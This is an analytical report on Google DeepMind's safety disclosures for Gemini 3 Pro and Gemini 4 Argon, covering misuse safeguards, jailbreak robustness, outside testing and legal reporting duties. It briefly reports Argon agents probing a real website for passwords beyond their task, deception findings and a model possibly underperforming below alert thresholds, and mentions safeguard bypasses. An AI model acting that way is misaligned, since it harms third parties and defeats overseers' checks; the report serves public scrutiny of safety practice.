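But a safeguard that permits whatever is easy to find online will often permit much of the help that Google's own tests found, because that help consists of finding and organising such information faster. In the CBRN tests, the model mainly helped an attacker by saving time on gathering and summarising public information. The outside cyber testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks.

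Google judged the time savings for CBRN too small to cause severe harm, so leaving them in place is consistent with its verdict. Time savings are a more serious problem for cyberattacks, because the danger in Google's threat model is that attacks become cheaper. To reduce that risk substantially, the safeguards would have to block the concrete help that saves attackers the most work, such as writing a new exploit for a particular target.

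### Do the safeguards substantially reduce the risk?

Google probably has its own estimate of how well its safeguards work, because Google DeepMind used its model of attack costs partly "to estimate the efficacy of our mitigations". Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI, $700,000 with an unrestricted model and $900,000 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards would have cut the attacker's savings from $300,000 to $100,000, or by two thirds, which most people would call substantial. If the attack cost $720,000 with the safeguarded model, the reduction would be only 7%. Google did not publish its estimate, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

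Two simpler measurements would also have helped. One is coverage, the share of harmful requests that the safeguards recognise when nobody is trying to fool them. The other is robustness, the share of those requests that they still stop when someone is. If coverage is *c* and robustness is *r*, the safeguards stop a share

*c* × *r*

of harmful requests from determined attackers. With 90% for both, they would stop 81%. With the same coverage but a robustness of 30%, they would stop only 27%. Even the higher figure may be too optimistic about the final outcome, since an attacker can try again after a refusal.

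Google reported neither figure. It said that red teams continually tested the safeguards, including against "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and that it used their feedback to make improvements. Readers also need to know how many weaknesses the teams found and how many remained at launch.

Outside safety testers used an earlier version of the model, and Google described their results as a baseline for judging how safety would improve as it added further safeguards. The results therefore can't show how much the later safeguards achieved, although Google said the tests "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk.

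*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis that covers the Gemini 3 Pro report, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow a developer's reasoning from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For cyberattacks, a reader can follow Google's reasoning as far as its conclusion that the model was below the critical level, but has only Google's assurance that the safeguards work.

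The release did not depend on this claim, because Google had placed the model below every critical level. If that verdict was right, the safeguards reduced a risk that was already acceptable. How well they worked matters most if the verdict was wrong and the model was more useful to attackers than the tests suggested.

### Independent measurements

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after its launch. The organisation's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its Risk Index, which averages a model's scores on six tests into a number from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a week after Gemini 3 Pro, was the safest at 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth, although it came first in the organisation's rankings of text and vision abilities. The newsletter did not give Gemini 3 Pro's Risk Index score.

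Only two of the six tests directly concern safeguards against misuse. One uses questions from the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how useful a model is for biology with both good and harmful uses. The other measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. The remaining four measure overconfidence on hard academic questions, willingness to give false answers under pressure, strategic deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful actions in text-based adventure games. None of the six specifically measures whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

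An average of such different tests is a poor guide to any one of them. A model that scored a perfect 0 on the two misuse tests and 60 on the other four would average 40, and so would a model with weak misuse safeguards that scored 60 on those two tests and 30 on the others. Ninth place is a reason to doubt that Gemini 3 Pro was among the safest models overall, but we can't tell from it whether Google's cyber safeguards worked.

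The newsletter also described Google's cyber findings as an admission that the model "exhibits risky behaviors". This confuses ability with behaviour, because the alert showed that the model could solve hard hacking exercises when Google asked it to, not that it tended to help criminals.

Android Authority reported that Aim Intelligence, a company that tests the security of AI systems, said it had bypassed Gemini 3's safeguards. A bypass shows that the safeguards can fail, but judging whether they substantially reduce the risk requires knowing how often they fail and how much effort it takes to bypass them.

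### Safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon

Google published much more evidence of this kind for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the critical level for biology. It wrote safety cases for the release, and about eight pages of Google DeepMind's report describe safeguards against misuse. Those pages cover both missing measurements, coverage and robustness to attack, with separate sections on each for cyber and for CBRN (or only its chemical and biological part).

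Google also controlled who could use the model. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google first offered Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. General release followed about two weeks later. Vetting partly solves the problem of telling defenders from criminals. Google can give vetted users the concrete help they need and set stricter limits for everyone else, whereas the rules it described for Gemini 3 Pro depended on the request and its apparent purpose.

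Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which summarised the account by Dragan and Popa, describes three layers of protection that the public version uses during a conversation. The first analyses the request and its context, the second looks for harmful requests that seem innocent, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation. In Google's tests, Argon blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models. This is a good sign if the extra blocked prompts were dangerous, but a model can also block more by refusing harmless questions.

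Argon followed hidden instructions in only 0.7% of prompt injection tests. That figure concerns the protection of users, so it can't be used to measure misuse. More relevantly, outside testers who tried to get past the biological safeguards unlocked less than 1% of the sub-tasks. That is much better evidence than anything Google published for Gemini 3 Pro. Its strength still depends on how hard the testers tried and which sub-tasks they unlocked, since help with the step where attackers usually fail could matter more than help with many easy ones. Google published no comparable figure in 2025, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the safeguards had improved.

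Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect the argument when developers write their own safety cases. Better test results don't remove this problem. They recommend outside review, but the framework requires approval only from a governance body inside Google.

Safeguards against misuse may also fail to stop a model from doing harm on its own initiative. *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a November 2026 experiment in which about 40 Argon agents probed a research organisation's real website for passwords and other sensitive data, even though the safeguards were on. The researchers had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, but had not asked them to attack the site. A filter for harmful requests could easily miss this, because the harm came from how the agents pursued the task.

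## Did the report answer complaints that Gemini safety documents were too thin?

The report answered the complaints only in part. Google published it with the model instead of weeks later, and it described the tests much more fully than the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro had. But Google left out many of the figures outsiders would need to check the report's conclusions, and did not name the outside testers. Google published only short summaries for the next Gemini models, but in October 2026 it published a report of more than 90 pages for Gemini 4 Argon.

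### A model without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests that day. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". She said Google would collect feedback from a limited release first and publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

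*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described three sets of promises that Google appeared to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including the results of dangerous capability tests, on all major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty to report. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to be open about their risk assessments and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part. The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified.

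The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling the card "meager". The card gave no red-teaming results, for example. Bankston suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or was now holding back results until a model reached all users. Google replied that it had not gone back on its commitments and would publish a fuller report once per model family.

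Other critics agreed with Bankston. According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that nobody could verify Google's safety commitments from so little information, published so late. Thomas Woodside noted that Google had last published dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

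On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included these tests. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

### The parliamentarians' letter

The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and the number later rose to 63. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and demanded that it treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each model which government agencies and other outsiders had tested it, and when.

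In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments. Google also gave TIME some of the missing names, saying it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and, only after the release, with the UK AI Security Institute.

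Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and explicitly violated its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The first charge is fairly weak, because the promise concerns testing rather than publication, and Google said it had tested the model before release. The second charge is stronger. Although the commitment sets no deadline, Google did not answer when journalists asked directly in April, and gave the answer to a magazine almost five months later.

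The letter was out of date on one point. It complained of a "minimal" card, although Google had published the longer version four months earlier. The complaints of 2025 can be separated into four:

- **Timing.** Google published its safety results weeks after people had started using the model.
- **Detail.** The first card said too little about the tests for anyone to judge them.
- **Outside testing.** Google did not say who had tested the model or what they had found.
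- **Comparability.** Google reported so irregularly that outsiders could not follow dangerous capabilities from one model to the next. Critics made this point less directly, through Woodside's remark about the long gap and Bankston's worry that variants of a model would get no results of their own.

### Timing

Google dealt with this complaint best, by making the Gemini 3 Pro report available at launch. Readers did not have to wonder, as Bankston had, whether the tests were complete.

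Google described its results on the 13 simulated cyberattacks as preliminary, although its conclusion about cyber risk depended on them. This is a drawback of publishing on time, but a minor one if the company later publishes the final results.

Google did not fully meet the letter's two demands about timing. Google DeepMind wrote that it assesses a new frontier model for its "first external deployment", which is close to the definition the parliamentarians wanted. But it did not say whether an experimental release counts as one, and it set no timetable for future reports.

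### Detail

The fair comparison is with the expanded card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the first card had very little detail. In the 9 May 2025 version, Google DeepMind had already defined the critical levels, explained the purpose of alert thresholds and given scores in several domains.

The November report still added a lot. It explained the threat models behind the critical levels, covered manipulation for the first time, and said how many attempts and what tools the model had in the cyber tests. By November, Google's own staff had also asked open-ended questions about chemical weapons, which they had not done in May. Google also discussed whether the model recognised tests and whether people could follow its written reasoning.

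Google gave more detail about Gemini 2.5 Pro in May than about Gemini 3 Pro in November in two respects. In May it published the model's average score on the AI research benchmark, 0.73, but in November it published a chart of the separate tasks without the average. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert, Google also said that its response plan included more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. It did not describe a plan for Gemini 3 Pro in that much detail.

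The table brings together what the November report contains and what it lacks.

| Subject | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Scores on multiple-choice tests, other findings in words | Scores for open-ended questions and red-teaming, results of the laboratory trial |
| Cyberattacks | Number of challenges solved, attempts per model | Success rates, partial progress in the simulated attacks |
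| Manipulation | Number of participants, odds ratios | Share of people who changed their minds, how often the model used manipulative techniques |
| AI research | Chart of scores on five tasks | Average score, effect of Gemini on Google's own research |
| Misalignment | Number of challenges solved, charts of scores | Score needed to solve a challenge, rate of deception in outside tests |
| Safeguards | Descriptions of measures | How many harmful requests they stop |
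| All domains | Definitions of the critical levels | Alert thresholds, width of the safety margin, names of outside testers |

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. A full account of the CBRN red-teaming could show an attacker which questions are worth asking, and the Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold such material. It is harder to defend leaving out a score for how much the model's answers helped, because the score would reveal very little to an attacker.

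Google's case for secrecy is weakest for the alert thresholds. If a threshold were solving eight of twelve hard hacking challenges, publishing it would not help an attacker. It would also be little help to a future model that read the threshold in its training data and aimed just below it, since the model could do almost as well by failing most of the tests. Publishing limits of this kind lets outsiders see when a company relaxes them, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

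Google later published some of the missing figures, including the average score on AI research in February 2026 and the manipulation figures in March. If it could publish them then, safety was probably not why it left them out in November. The large manipulation study may not have been ready, but Google must have had the average score, since it had compared that score with the alert threshold.

Mowshowitz found the report "highly frustrating to read" because Google repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He was especially annoyed by the description of safeguards that "may" be in use, which he called defensive corporate language. He did not think Google was wrong to release the model and was considering using it as his main assistant. He also praised Google for testing manipulation, and said other major developers were wrong not to treat it as a top-level threat.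 But he concluded that Google had to do better on disclosure.

He is right that numbers are missing, as the table shows, but his inference that the unpublished numbers must be bad is less well supported. Companies also leave out figures because they are unfinished, because lawyers object, or because nobody insisted on including them.

### Outside testing

Google reported findings from outside testers in all five domains. The CBRN section of the May card had covered only Google's own tests. Google also published the unfavourable finding about strategic deception, which suggests it did not want only reassuring quotations.

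Google does not name the testers in the report. It calls them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several worked on a domain. In the launch post, however, Google's executives wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had provided independent assessments. This partly met the letter's third demand, and early access was an improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only after release. But Google did not say which organisation had tested what, or when.

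Readers need to know who tested a model because the reliability of a finding depends on who produced it. If an organisation with long experience of testing for deception finds that a model can't sabotage research, that deserves more weight than the same finding from a newcomer. A named tester can also object publicly if the developer misrepresents its work, while readers have only the developer's summary if the tester is anonymous.

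In the November report, Google gave no details about how much access external testers had to Gemini 3 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives some details for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers of that model had at most black-box access, which means they could send it prompts and read its answers but could not examine its inner workings. Google turned off the safety filters for them and let them send more requests than ordinary customers could, though still with a limit. The longest continuous access lasted between three and five weeks.

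### Testing an earlier version

The outside testers, like Google's own staff in the CBRN and misalignment tests, worked on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro because testing can take weeks and developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. If Google had given outside testers only the final version, it would have had to delay the launch or publish their findings late, and critics had complained in the spring about late publication.

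Google justified using results from an earlier version by citing general tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning, which showed no material change between the versions. It also ran a few extra CBRN checks on the final version. It did not say how old the earlier version was, what had changed since, or how large a change would have counted as material.

The May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a rough check of this reasoning because it gives results for two versions released six weeks apart. On the main cyber benchmark, the older version solved 21 of 48 challenges and the newer one solved 22. This result supports Google's assumption that neighbouring versions have similar dangerous abilities.

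The two versions differed more in behaviour. On Google's measure of how well a model follows instructions while remaining safe, the older version scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer one scored 10.9 points higher. A few weeks of further training can evidently change how a model behaves without changing its hacking ability much.

Google's justification is therefore good for tests of what the model can do, such as the CBRN questions, but much weaker for the outside tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. Further training could have changed how honest the final version was, and a coding benchmark would not have shown the change.

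### Comparability

Most of the report's charts show Gemini 3 Pro's scores beside those of earlier Gemini models, and Google warned where better tools made the comparison inexact. Readers can therefore see roughly how the models differ without consulting other documents.

The report is hard to compare with earlier documents. In the May model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, but in November Google gave the Gemini 2.5 models' score as 6. A newer version of the model or additional attempts could explain the increase, but Google did not mention the increase. Gemini 3 Pro solved either seven or five more challenges than its predecessor, depending on which score is the right baseline.

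The stealth results are also hard to compare because the number of challenges changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 in May, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 in November. If the older model had solved the missing challenge, both models solved one of the remaining four. Otherwise, the newer model did worse. The charts help with the comparison, but Google did not explain why one challenge was missing.

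A short table listing every change to the tests since the last report would solve most of these problems without revealing anything dangerous.

### How independent raters graded Google

Several groups rate AI companies on openness and safety, but most of their ratings came too early to include the Gemini 3 Pro report or measured something else.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, with a point for each piece of information that a company adequately disclosed. Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. It published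 one set of grades in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) and a newer set in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Rating | Google's result | Did it take the report into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | In the middle group, which averaged 36 out of 100; six points lower than in 2024 | No, the scores were final before October 2025 |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 20%, with a median of 18% and a top score of 34% | No, they rated only frameworks |
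| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C | No, the evidence ended on 8 November 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | C overall, C+ for risk assessment, B- for information sharing | Possibly, the evidence ended on 3 June 2026 |

The transparency index reveals little about dangerous capability tests, because most of its indicators cover other subjects. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the company 5 of 20 points for training data. Google declined to give many details, saying they could help attackers tamper with the data. Its six-point drop is also hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues changed many indicators after 2024.

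A few of the indicators apply to the November report. Google would probably have earned the point for assessing risks before release and publishing the results when the model came out. The report by itself would probably not have earned the points for naming the outside organisations that tested the model, publishing how well its safeguards work, or providing the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the risk tests. Anyone can look up some of those tests, though, such as the AI research benchmark.

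Stelling and colleagues gave Google its lowest score, 11%, for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Google did better at identifying risks, and was the only company whose framework covered all four risk areas the researchers suggested. They warn that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their scores are based on firm promises rather than good practice, so a company could score well and still run poor tests.

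The July 2026 index is the only one of these ratings that could have reflected the report. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that Google answered. The risk assessment grade covers each company's current flagship models, and Google had released newer models than Gemini 3 Pro by June. The reviewers may still have used the report, because Google referred to it in later model cards, but the institute does not mention it in its summary of Google's progress. Google's overall grade stayed in the C range, unchanged from December.

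### What Google published for later models

Google did not make the 25-page report its standard for every release. It reused the Gemini 3 Pro results for the less capable Gemini 3 Flash. This was a sensible way to save work on capability tests, since a weaker model is unlikely to reach a level that a stronger one did not. The reasoning is less convincing for tendencies such as deception, which could be stronger in a smaller model.

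Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, so Google could not use the same argument. It ran new tests but published only a summary in the model card. In July, Google reused those results for Gemini 3.6 Flash. To find out why Google considered that model safe, a reader had to go from its model card to the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then to the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro.

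That month, Google DeepMind's website still listed only one safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises there to publish full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, but it had published only the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The level of detail was again close to what critics had complained about in 2025, although Google now published its summaries on time and readers could look up the methods.

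Google became more open about some of its outside partners. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a small Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The test uses cryptography to keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train later models to do well on them. This shows that Google can name its partners without difficulty, but naming them for a test of a small model is no substitute for naming those who test its most capable models.

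The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is the first that clearly goes beyond the one for Gemini 3 Pro. It has a section on outside testing near the beginning, followed by one on work with other third parties, and it covers outside testing again in the chapters on CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers what happens after launch, including monitoring and action against users' accounts, which Google had not described for Gemini 3 Pro.

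Google had more to explain this time because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a critical level. The model with the least reassuring results therefore got the longest report. This is reasonable, but readers also need detail when a company says a model is safe, because the company is then asking them to accept a release without further safeguards.

### What the law requires

Google's promises from 2023 and 2024 were voluntary. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that have since given safety frameworks legal weight. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of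 a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Both texts also deal with individual models. The EU code asks signatories to write a safety and security report on each model that poses systemic risk and to give it to the AI Office. The report is not automatically public, and signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

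SB 53 requires developers to publish more. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The California law took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply when Google published the Gemini 3 Pro report. It requires developers to publish the summaries no later than the model, which addresses the 2025 complaint about timing. It requires less detail than Google provided in November 2025. A few pages in a model card could be enough, and a developer can describe how far outsiders were involved without naming them.
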